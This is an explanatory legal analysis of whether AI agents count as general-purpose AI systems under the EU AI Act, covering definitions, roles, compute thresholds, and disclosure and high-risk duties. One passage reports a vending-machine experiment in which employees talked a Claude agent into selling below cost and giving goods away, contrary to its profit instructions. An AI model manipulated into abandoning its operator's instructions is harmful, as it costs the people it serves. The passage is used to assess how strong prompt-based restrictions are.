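# Whether AI agent products are "general-purpose AI systems" under the EU AI Act

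## What is a general-purpose AI system, and how does it differ from a general-purpose AI model?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages, the last of them in August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended it in July 2026. The Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model, typically a large language model, that can be a component of many different products.

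AI agents came into wide use only after legislators had settled this scheme. An agent is software that pursues a goal over a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service, with limited human direction. The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the definitions of AI system and general-purpose AI model enough to cover them, though it calls its thinking "only preliminary". The Act also defines a third term, general-purpose AI system, which draws on the other two. Whether an agent product meets that definition depends first on how the three relate to each other.

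### The three definitions

The broadest definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, is that of an AI system, at point 1. An AI system is a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change this wording or the definitions of provider and deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes through the elements of the definition and finds that an agent satisfies each one. For example, an agent that sends an email or edits a database is influencing a virtual environment.

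Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model, which is a component of an AI system, as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into many downstream products. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not been released on the market. The Act does not define "AI model" itself. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) interpret the term as a trained mathematical artefact that is necessary but not sufficient for an AI system.

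Article 3(66) combines the two definitions. A general-purpose AI system must meet the full definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) and be "based on a general-purpose AI model", as defined in Article 3(63). It must also have "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", both when people use it directly and when someone builds it into another AI system.

The capability condition distinguishes a general-purpose AI system from other products that contain a language model. Hacker and Holweg call Article 3(66) a "bridge concept" and describe a model as becoming a general-purpose AI system once someone wraps it in an interface and gives it a deployment context or an operational purpose. That description is slightly too broad. A program that runs on a general-purpose model but can only sort incoming invoices has an interface and a purpose, and it is an AI system, but it is not a general-purpose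 one because it cannot serve a variety of purposes. It is harder to say whether a typical agent can, and the definition alone does not settle the question.

### Which parts of an agent are the model

Recital 97 of the Act distinguishes models from systems. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. They are not binding as articles are, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the text. According to the passage quoted in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components to become systems, and the recital's only example is a user interface.

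When a user types a request to an agent, the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around the model, combines it with standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model as text. If the model's reply is a request to use a tool, such as a calendar search, the scaffolding runs the search and sends the result back to the model as new input. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit.

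Under recital 97's division, the model is the set of weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training that turn input text into output text. The scaffolding, tools, stored memory and interface are the further components that, together with the model, make up the system. The Commission similarly reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model and will usually be an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface.

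Hacker and Holweg note that the Act does not address additions that are close to the model but fall short of a deployable product. Their example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. They treat it as part of the system rather than the model, which seems right because retrieval changes the model's input but not its weights.

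### Model provider, system provider, deployer

The Act assigns duties by role, and one agent can involve several companies. For example, a start-up in Lisbon might sell, under its own brand, an AI office assistant that reads a user's mail, books meetings and files expense claims. A Californian developer trained the language model inside the assistant and sells access to that model in Europe through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests.

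Under Article 3(3), a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The Californian developer is therefore the provider of a model, and the Lisbon start-up is the provider of a system. The start-up would still be the provider if it had hired a contractor to write all the code. An accountancy firm that gives the assistant to its staff is a deployer, because it uses an AI system under its authority. Someone who uses the assistant at home to plan a holiday is not a deployer, because Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional activity. A company can place a model on the market, but the Act applies the terms "deployer" and "putting into service" only to systems.

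The start-up is also a downstream provider, which Article 3(68) defines as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. The definition includes a company that builds an agent on its own model. Such a company has the duties for both models and systems.

According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent built on a third party's model creates two things to regulate, and a different company may be responsible for each. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a practical problem with this split. The model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The agent builder knows the tools and the setting but depends on the developer for information about how the model behaves.

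### When an agent builder also becomes a model provider

The start-up's position changes if it releases its own model or modifies someone else's heavily enough. The main guidance on this is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025). They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

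The Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model is that it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetical steps, to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters, or weights, on a large amount of data. Because the threshold measures compute, a smaller model can exceed it while a larger one does not. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23 because it was trained on about eleven times as much text.

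The criterion can misclassify a model in either direction, in which case the model's actual generality decides. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe speech competently.

An agent builder that trains a model above the threshold and releases it inside its own agent has also placed the model on the market. Few builders do this. More often they fine-tune someone else's model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own examples. The Commission considers a fine-tuner the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

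Suppose the Lisbon start-up takes a model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of example office tasks. The guidelines give an approximation for the training compute of language models with the common dense transformer design, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

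- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- The start-up's fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) = 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 2,500. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the test here depends only on the amount of training data. To become a model provider, the start-up would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

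If a builder does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The start-up's model falls below the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, so its threshold would normally be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The start-up would still be below this by a factor of 40. But the threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than sixty times higher, if the original's compute were known, so a builder planning heavy fine-tuning has good reason to get that figure from the developer.

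Prompts, retrieval and tool calls do not count towards training compute. The guidelines' annex on training compute does not mention them, but this follows from its definition, which for ordinary general-purpose models counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A long system prompt, a search through company files and a call to a calendar all use computing power, in some cases a great deal over a year, but none of them changes the model's weights. An agent with dozens of tools built on an unmodified model therefore scores zero on the one-third test, even if it can do much more than the model alone.

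For models with systemic risk, the compute count is broader. It generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. A builder that has such a model attempt thousands of practice tasks and then trains it on the successful attempts should probably count the compute used for all the attempts, including the failed ones. Running the finished agent for customers still does not add to the count.

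It can be unclear who modified a model, because many builders fine-tune through the developer's API and never hold the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. A builder that counts as the provider of the modified model generally has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the builder must also meet the obligations for such models.

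A builder can become a model provider without training a model. This can happen when a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and the builder integrates it into an agent and sells the agent in the EU. The guidelines treat the model as entering the EU market with the agent. The developer is normally still the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including integration into products for the EU market, the builder becomes the provider. Among other duties, it would then have to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The relief for modifiers may not apply, because the builder has not modified the model. For a small company, the exclusion clause in a model licence may matter far more than the one-third test.

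### Where the category came from

The legal concept of a general-purpose AI system predates that of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which fits poorly with technology that has no single purpose. The Council of the EU (2022), where the member states' governments negotiate, tried to address this problem in a compromise text of May 2022. The text defined a general purpose AI system as one that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", for example translation, question answering and the recognition of speech or images. It also devoted a separate title to these systems, with an article on how they were to comply.

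A later compromise that year, also from the Council of the EU (2022), softened the duties. Selected requirements would no longer apply directly to general purpose systems; the Commission would first specify in a further legal act how they should apply. The position that the governments adopted on 6 December 2022 kept the separate title, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*.

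The European Parliament wanted to regulate foundation models instead, before anyone built them into a product. A negotiating note of 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), merged the two approaches. It attached most of the new duties to a new category, the general-purpose AI model, but still proposed some duties for systems. If a general-purpose system could be used directly in even one high-risk scenario, its provider would have had to state the high-risk uses in the instructions and make the system comply with adapted requirements. In the final Act, the chapter on general-purpose AI, Chapter V, covers only models. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, accordingly treats general-purpose AI systems as a subset of AI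 systems that the chapter does not address.

The definition also no longer depends on the provider's intention. Under the May 2022 wording, the Lisbon start-up could have argued that it intended its assistant only for office administration. Under Article 3(66), the test is what the system can do, although intended purpose still matters elsewhere in the Act, above all in deciding which systems are high-risk.

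The November 2023 note already included the capability test, but worded it more loosely. It required the system to be based on "an AI model that has the capability to serve" various purposes, which left unclear whether the model or the system needed the capability and allowed any AI model as the base. The final text requires a general-purpose AI model and, by adding "and which", applies the capability test to the system. An agent built on a versatile model is therefore a general-purpose AI system only if the finished agent, with whatever limits its builder has put on it, can also serve a variety of purposes.

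## Does an agent built on another company's model meet the definition?

Article 3(66) sets four conditions: the product must be an AI system, be based on a general-purpose AI model, be able to serve a variety of purposes, and be able to do so both in direct use and as part of other systems. None of the conditions concerns who made the model, so the definition would apply to the Lisbon start-up's office assistant in the same way if the start-up had trained the model itself.

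Politicians and lawyers have argued most about whether an agent is an AI system, a question that now has a fairly clear answer. For most agents, classification as a general-purpose AI system depends on whether they can serve a variety of purposes.

### Is an agent an AI system?

In September 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would apply to agents. *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he was worried about autonomous operation and misuse, and pointed to rapid launches by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, replied with what *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes as "preliminary observations". *Agents and the EU Act* (2026), a blog post by the security company Netskope,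 quotes her main statement, that the Act's risk-based rules apply "to the extent that AI agents are AI systems", which left open whether they are.

Lagodinsky noticed the gap and asked again, objecting that agents "are specifically designed to perform actions", whereas the Act's definition "appears to focus on systems that produce outputs". Article 3(1) mentions predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and a bank transfer is not obviously any of these. If he were right, an agent that buys a plane ticket might not be an AI system, even though a chatbot that recommends the flight would be.

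The Act's wording gives good reasons to reject that result. Hacker and Holweg treat the listed outputs as examples because the list begins with "such as". They add that an agent's actions depend on text or numbers that the model has already produced. They also point out that the code that carries out a payment is usually deterministic. But the inference that Article 3(1) requires has already taken place when the model requests the payment, and that request is itself an output that leads to the payment. Recital 12 also explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which suggests that the Act covers systems that act. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge a contrary view, citing Moreau and Henning (2026).

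The European Commission became less guarded in July 2026. Its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that an AI system's response to a person can include "any type of content or actions". They also extend the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI to agents that manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or make purchases. The remark about actions explains what it means for a system to "interact" with someone under Article 50, and does not interpret Article 3(1). But the duty applies only to AI systems, so the Commission must have accepted that these agents are AI systems when it extended the duty to them. Three weeks later, Netskope still thought the Commission had avoided the question of whether actions are outputs, although the guidelines come close to answering it.

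The law firm Bristows, in its *Spotlight on agentic AI*, expects the definition to apply to agents almost always. It suggests that an agent fits the definition better than a chatbot does, because a person decides what happens to a chatbot's text.

Some doubt remains about very simple products. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the central criterion, the ability to "infer how to generate outputs", is still vague when applied to real examples. A company could market a script that follows fixed rules as an "agent", even though the script might not infer anything. The Commission's transparency guidelines exclude traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies for this reason. An agent that uses a language model to choose its next step clearly meets the criterion.

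### Is it based on a general-purpose model?

Agents usually meet the condition of being based on a general-purpose AI model. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about research at the non-profit The Future Society, defines agents technically as general-purpose models with scaffolding on top, which makes the condition true by definition. In its answer on the AI Act Service Desk, its public help page for the Act, the European Commission says only that agents "typically" meet the condition, because people use the word "agent" for too many different things.

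If an agent runs on a large language model from a major developer, there is little doubt that the model is general-purpose. Training the model inside the Lisbon start-up's assistant, for example, took 63 times the compute in the Commission's indicative criterion.

The exceptions are agents built entirely on specialised models. A trading agent whose only model predicts prices and places orders is an AI system and may be highly autonomous, but it falls outside Article 3(66) because it is not based on a general-purpose model.

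The definition is harder to apply to agents that combine several models. Hacker and Holweg describe agents that save money and energy by sending routine requests to small or specialised models and keeping a large model for the difficult ones. If a general-purpose model does the planning, the agent is based on that model in any ordinary sense of the words, however many small models work under it. But another agent might use a specialised model to make every decision and a large language model only to turn the result into a polite email. It would be hard to describe that agent as "based on" the large language model, but the Act gives no measure of how central the general-purpose model must be.

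### Can it serve a variety of purposes?

Hacker and Holweg, who give the fullest reading of this condition, argue that an agent can be a general-purpose AI system if the underlying model enables it to handle "a sufficiently broad range of tasks". They cite *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, for the same position. They also stress that the criterion is capability rather than actual use, so an agent that a deployer restricts to a few tasks still qualifies if it retains the capability to do more.

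The underlying model's abilities matter, but they are probably not enough to make a product a general-purpose AI system. If they were, every product built on a general-purpose model would qualify, even a program that only sorts invoices. The capability condition would then add nothing to the requirement that the system be "based on a general-purpose AI model", and the Court of Justice generally avoids interpretations that leave part of a provision without effect.

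Under Recital 100, too, a system that contains a general-purpose model counts as a general-purpose AI system "when, due to this integration," it has the capability to serve a variety of purposes. The word "when" suggests that integration does not always have this result.

The Act does not say how many purposes make a "variety", but its wording helps a little. Article 3(63) describes models by the "tasks" they can perform, while Article 3(66) describes systems by the "purposes" they can serve. An agent that searches the web, compares prices, fills in a form and sends a confirmation performs four tasks, but may do them all for the single purpose of buying train tickets. An agent's generality therefore depends on how many different purposes a user can pursue with it, and counting its tools or steps overstates that generality.

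This question matters because much of the market consists of narrow agents. Hacker and Holweg cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in early 2025. They also explain that builders like narrow agents because they cost less to build and test and are easier to reuse elsewhere.

### Limits set by the provider and limits set by the deployer

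Hacker and Holweg's example, in which a deployer narrows an agent, does not establish that limits built in by the provider are also irrelevant. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because the provider decides what the product is. Its tool list, permission checks and filters are components of the system, as the user interface is, so a limit the provider builds in changes what the system can do. A deployer's restriction comes later and changes only how one customer uses the same product. For example, an accountancy firm that switches on only two of an agent's forty connections to other software is still using a product that has all forty.

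A provider can also remove its own limits with a software update, but this would produce a different version of the product, which the provider would have to classify again. The possibility of an update does not mean that the current version already has the wider capability. Otherwise, every program would count as having the capabilities of its possible successors.

A more serious worry is that a provider could evade the definition by adding a nominal restriction and declaring its agent narrow. Checking how the restriction works addresses this. If the agent only has tools for reservations, and the surrounding code discards any output that is not a reservation, a user cannot get it to do anything else. A system prompt instruction to discuss only restaurants is much weaker, because it leaves the model's other capabilities in place and relies on the model to decline other requests.

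An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe shows how weak such instructions can be. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later, better version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These were 2025 models, and everything they did was still broadly part of running a shop. Even so, they could still make a loss despite being told to make a profit, just as an agent told to stick to one subject would still be able to discuss others.

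Terms of service are weaker still. The Commission takes a similar position on high-risk classification in draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues discuss. Under that draft, a disclaimer alone does not keep a versatile system out of the high-risk category. That classification concerns a system's intended purpose, and a disclaimer has even less bearing on what the system can do.

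A deployer can also become a provider. The European Commission considers a company the provider of a new system if it modifies someone else's generative AI system and then puts it into service under its own name. The first provider remains responsible for the original. A hotel chain would probably become a provider this way if it bought a general agent, removed every tool except room bookings and launched the result under its own brand. There would then be two systems to classify, and only the original would be general-purpose.

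A product made up of several narrow agents can also be general-purpose. Many products have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a request into parts and hands each part to a specialised sub-agent. According to Bristows, the sub-agents are separate AI systems if they are placed on the market independently, but part of a single system if they work only as internal components. In the second case, the definition applies to the combined product. That product might meet the capability condition even if its travel, spreadsheet and drafting sub-agents would each fail it alone. Hacker and Holweg likewise expect an orchestrating agent built on a leading language model to qualify.

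### Must it suit both direct use and integration?

The definition in Article 3(66) joins direct use and integration with "both" and "as well as". Under the looser wording of Recital 100, a general-purpose AI system "can be used directly, or it may be integrated into other AI systems". Gardhouse and colleagues also paraphrase the Article 3(66) definition loosely, with "either" and "or".

The difference could matter if the article is read literally. Suppose a company offers its agent only as a phone app, with no API and with terms that forbid customers from building it into anything else. Customers can use the agent directly but apparently cannot integrate it, so the company could argue that the agent falls outside the definition. The recital is not binding and cannot simply overrule the article.

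The argument is still weak. The condition concerns capability, and a contractual ban does not make integration technically impossible. Agents are particularly easy to integrate because they accept instructions in plain language. Hacker and Holweg mention protocols for connecting agents to each other, and even without these, a second agent could operate the phone app by reading the screen and typing. It would also be odd if a provider could take a versatile agent out of the category by withholding an API, since that would not change what the agent can do for its users.

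So the two texts probably give the same result for nearly all agents. The literal reading might change the result for an agent sealed inside a device, such as a toy or a household robot, where no other system can reach it. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have addressed such a case.

### What the Commission has committed itself to

The Commission now treats agents as AI systems, but it has been much less clear about whether they are general-purpose AI systems. On 16 April 2026, Virkkunen came nearest to saying that they are when she told Lagodinsky at a hearing, "Mainly they have elements of the general-purpose AI systems," as Netskope records it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, reported that she gave this as the reason the Act covers agents.

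It is difficult to derive a legal position from Virkkunen's spoken answer at the hearing. A product either meets the definition in Article 3(66) or does not, and the Act has no separate status for products with "elements" of a general-purpose AI system. Virkkunen may have been thinking of Chapter V, which covers only the models inside agents, or may have meant that most agents meet the definition.

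The European Commission's written answer on the Service Desk instead relies on the definitions of AI system and general-purpose AI model, and does not mention Article 3(66). The current text includes the high-risk dates from the Digital Omnibus, which suggests that the Commission revised it after Virkkunen spoke and still saw no need to cite Article 3(66). The July guidelines refer to AI systems "including AI agents and GPAI systems", which allows for a large overlap between the two groups but does not equate them.

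The scholars' views are closer to each other than to Virkkunen's. Hacker and Holweg write that agents "may additionally qualify" as general-purpose systems. Gardhouse and colleagues treat general-purpose systems as possible, but expect system providers generally to offer narrower applications. Nannini and colleagues consider classifying an agent's architecture less important than making a complete inventory of its external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such an inventory is also the best evidence of whether an agent meets the capability condition, because it shows what the finished product can do.

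### Four cases

The Lisbon start-up's office assistant is the easiest case, and it is a general-purpose AI system. It is plainly an AI system based on a general-purpose model, and it can serve many purposes because it takes requests in free text and can read and write any document in the user's mailbox. One customer can have it translate a supplier's contract, another can have it draft a job advertisement, and someone at home can plan a holiday with it. The start-up might argue that mail, meetings and expenses are all office administration and therefore one purpose. That argument would be much better if the start-up replaced the text box with three buttons, each starting a fixed routine.

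A restaurant-booking agent may or may not be a general-purpose AI system, depending on whether its provider has actually limited it to bookings. Hacker and Holweg use such an agent as an example of a system outside the high-risk categories, but that is a separate question. If the provider has the model extract only a place, a time and a number of guests from the user's message, and its code passes only those fields to a reservation service and replies from a template, the product is not a general-purpose system. The model can do other tasks, but users cannot access those abilities through the product. If the provider has instead taken a general agent with a web browser and merely told it in the prompt to handle only restaurants, a persistent user may well get it to do something else, such as buy shoes. That agent probably does qualify, even though the two products look the same in an advertisement.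 A general agent that a restaurant group has restricted to bookings for its own staff also qualifies, because the deployer, not the provider, imposed the restriction.

Whether coding agents meet the definition is contested. Hacker and Holweg conclude that an agent capable of general-purpose code generation meets the thresholds for both a general-purpose model and a general-purpose system, partly because the Commission counts code as text in its criterion for general-purpose models. That supports their conclusion about the model, but it does not show that the finished agent serves a variety of purposes, and writing software is arguably a single purpose.

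The better argument is that an agent that can write and run any program can analyse sales figures, convert a film archive or send a thousand emails, so it very likely qualifies, regardless of what its makers call it. Nannini and colleagues list a terminal, cloud infrastructure and package managers among the things a typical coding agent connects to, and report that a draft European cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. A coding agent that can only propose changes to one company's repository and run that repository's tests could reasonably be considered narrow.

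An open-source agent framework shipped without a model may fail the first condition. It contains the loop, the memory and the connections to tools, but nothing in it infers outputs from inputs until someone adds a model. The Commission's transparency guidelines cover this kind of product by exempting free and open-source components, including software and tools for integration into an AI system, that do not themselves constitute an AI system "in part or in whole". The words "in part" are hard to apply literally, since every component eventually becomes part of a system. They make most sense if they refer to packages that already contain a working system alongside other material.

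Hacker and Holweg ask whether some general-purpose frameworks might instead count as models. But they describe a model as a trained mathematical artefact, and by that description a framework with no trained weights cannot be one.

Whoever completes the framework is in a different position. *Mind The Gap* (2026) gives the example of a deployer that takes an open-weight model, runs it in an execution loop from the LangChain framework and gives it access to a live database. However, the European Commission treats an organisation as a provider, not just a deployer, if it develops an interactive system in-house and puts it into service for its own use under its own name. The company would therefore have to classify the assembled agent, which would often be a general-purpose AI system if the model is unrestricted and has broad database access. A framework that includes a model, or connects to one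 automatically on first launch, is also hard to describe as a mere component, because its publisher has supplied nearly everything the agent needs to work and the customer may only have to add a password.

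## What duties follow for the company that offers the agent?

Classifying an agent as a general-purpose AI system adds very little to its provider's duties. Few of the Act's operative provisions use the term. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate content, "including general-purpose AI systems", to mark that content as artificial. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who gives an existing system, "including a general-purpose AI system", a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. Article 75 covers supervision.

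The first two rules also cover other AI systems, as the word "including" shows. If the Lisbon start-up convinced a regulator that its assistant was too narrow for Article 3(66), it would still have to mark the assistant's output. Hacker and Holweg therefore call the distinction between general-purpose systems and other AI systems "largely a theoretical one". The extra duties in Chapter V fall on the provider of the model, here the Californian developer.

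An agent's generality does not directly change the company's formal duties, but it has an indirect effect. The Act's heaviest system-level duties depend on a product's intended purpose, which is hard to determine for a general agent.

The prohibitions in Article 5 also apply to general-purpose agents. Hacker and Holweg think a provider breaches the bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring if its agent is merely capable of the prohibited behaviour. That seems too strict, since Article 5(1)(a) concerns a system that "deploys" manipulative techniques, and almost any fluent language model could manipulate someone if told to. The European Commission says only that providers may need safeguards against prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

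### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The law firm Paul Weiss points out in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* that this duty applies whether or not the system is general-purpose.

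There are two exceptions. The first covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, unless the public can use them to report offences. The second covers cases in which the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers or an internal assistant for trained staff. They exclude systems open to the general public if users may include vulnerable people who might not recognise the AI. The Lisbon start-up could perhaps rely on the second exception for accountants, but not for people who use the assistant at home or for strangers who receive its messages.

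Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will interact with people, it should build and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also remind its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

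The text of Article 50(1) refers only to informing people that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission bases the duty to name the user on the need for accountability when someone delegates authority to an agent. That reasoning is sensible, but a court might not find a breach of Article 50(1) if an agent clearly identified itself as AI but did not name its user.

One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it. A sentence in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not sufficient, so the Lisbon start-up cannot rely on its product's description. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, already uses the Commission's four conditions for an interactive system in its advice to providers.

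### Does an email to a restaurant need a label?

Suppose a user asks the office assistant to book a table for six. The agent first tries the restaurant's automated reservation system, where there is no person to inform. The system rejects groups of more than four, so the agent emails the restaurant and the manager reads the message.

Hacker and Holweg see no duty to disclose in this case. The email is addressed to a human manager, but in their view the manager does not interact directly with the system. They would require disclosure only when an agent works as a chatbot that people engage with in real time.

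They wrote in April 2026, three months before the final guidelines, which suggest the opposite. The European Commission lists email as a channel of interaction. It describes direct interaction as "typically" real-time or near real-time, but includes a system's ability to write and send messages to people. It gives making bookings as one example of what agents do. Paragraph 36 gives an email from an AI agent with an AI label at the top as one example of disclosure.

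The Commission's reading is more convincing if the agent also handles the reply. If the manager writes back that only nine o'clock is free and the agent accepts, they have negotiated a booking with no other person between them, even if their messages are ten minutes apart. Hacker and Holweg's reading is more convincing for a single notice that nobody can answer, because the Commission itself defines interaction as the capability for a two-way exchange.

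A provider rarely knows in advance which kind of email its agent will send, so the safe course is to begin every email with a line stating that an AI agent wrote it for a named user. The disclosure duty does not apply if the agent only drafts the email and the user reads and sends it. It still applies if the user merely has the chance to step in.

### Marking what the agent produces

The same email also falls under Article 50(2), which requires a mark that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata. The provider must also offer a way to detect the mark. The provider cannot use a hidden mark to satisfy Article 50(1) or a label that the manager can read to satisfy Article 50(2).

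For agents, the European Commission limits this duty to text, images, audio and video that people will perceive. The duty does not cover an agent's intermediate reasoning, web requests or browser clicks, nor does it cover source code or messages that only other machines read. The assistant's attempt to use the reservation system therefore needs no mark, but its email does. A coding agent's provider need not mark the program the agent writes, but would have to ensure that a written report about the program is marked.

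The marking duty also does not apply to systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. A user's letter needs no mark if the assistant corrects its spelling, but these exceptions do not cover a letter the assistant writes from a one-line instruction. There is a separate exception for law enforcement.

The Lisbon start-up may use a marking technique that the Californian developer has built into the model, but it must still show that its own product complies. Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The feasibility limit matters for a three-line email, which has little room for a watermark and loses its metadata when someone copies the text. One way to demonstrate compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice from June 2026. The Commission expects companies that do not sign the code to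 explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with it. The code does not cover Article 50(1).

The Digital Omnibus gave generative systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026, including general-purpose ones, until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, as the Irish law firm William Fry explains in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. That period is now over. Paul Weiss gives a later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection interoperable. Agents launched on or after 2 August 2026 did not get the December extension, and the duty to disclose under Article 50(1) had no transitional period.

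### When the user of the agent has to disclose

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which under Article 3(60) include convincing fake images, audio or video of objects, places and events as well as people. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Law enforcement is again exempt, and lighter rules apply to deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works.

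In an example from Hacker and Holweg, the rule for text applies to a firm whose agent collects news overnight and sends it to the public as a morning newsletter. The firm has to label the newsletter if it concerns matters of public interest and no editor looks at it before it goes out. The agent's provider has this duty only if it is also the deployer, as the Lisbon start-up would be if it used its own assistant to publish such a newsletter.

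The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. If the Lisbon start-up had a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine would be €120,000.

A company does not avoid these duties by releasing its agent as open source. Article 2(12), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Nearly every agent talks to people or writes for them, so the exemption will seldom help the provider of a complete agent. It is more useful to developers of systems that work in the background.

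### When is a general-purpose agent high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws cover and that must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. It is high-risk under Article 6(2) if it is intended for one of the uses in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and some uses in education. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as shown in the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation.

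A narrow agent is fairly easy to classify. An agent sold for sorting job applications is high-risk, while one sold for booking restaurant tables normally is not. Nannini and colleagues stress that the company's duties can differ greatly depending on what the agent does, even when the language model and tools are the same.

There are two competing readings for general agents. The first comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, if a provider presents a product as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the product's intended purpose will include those uses, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The product is then high-risk. An exclusion in the terms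 of service does not prevent this if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

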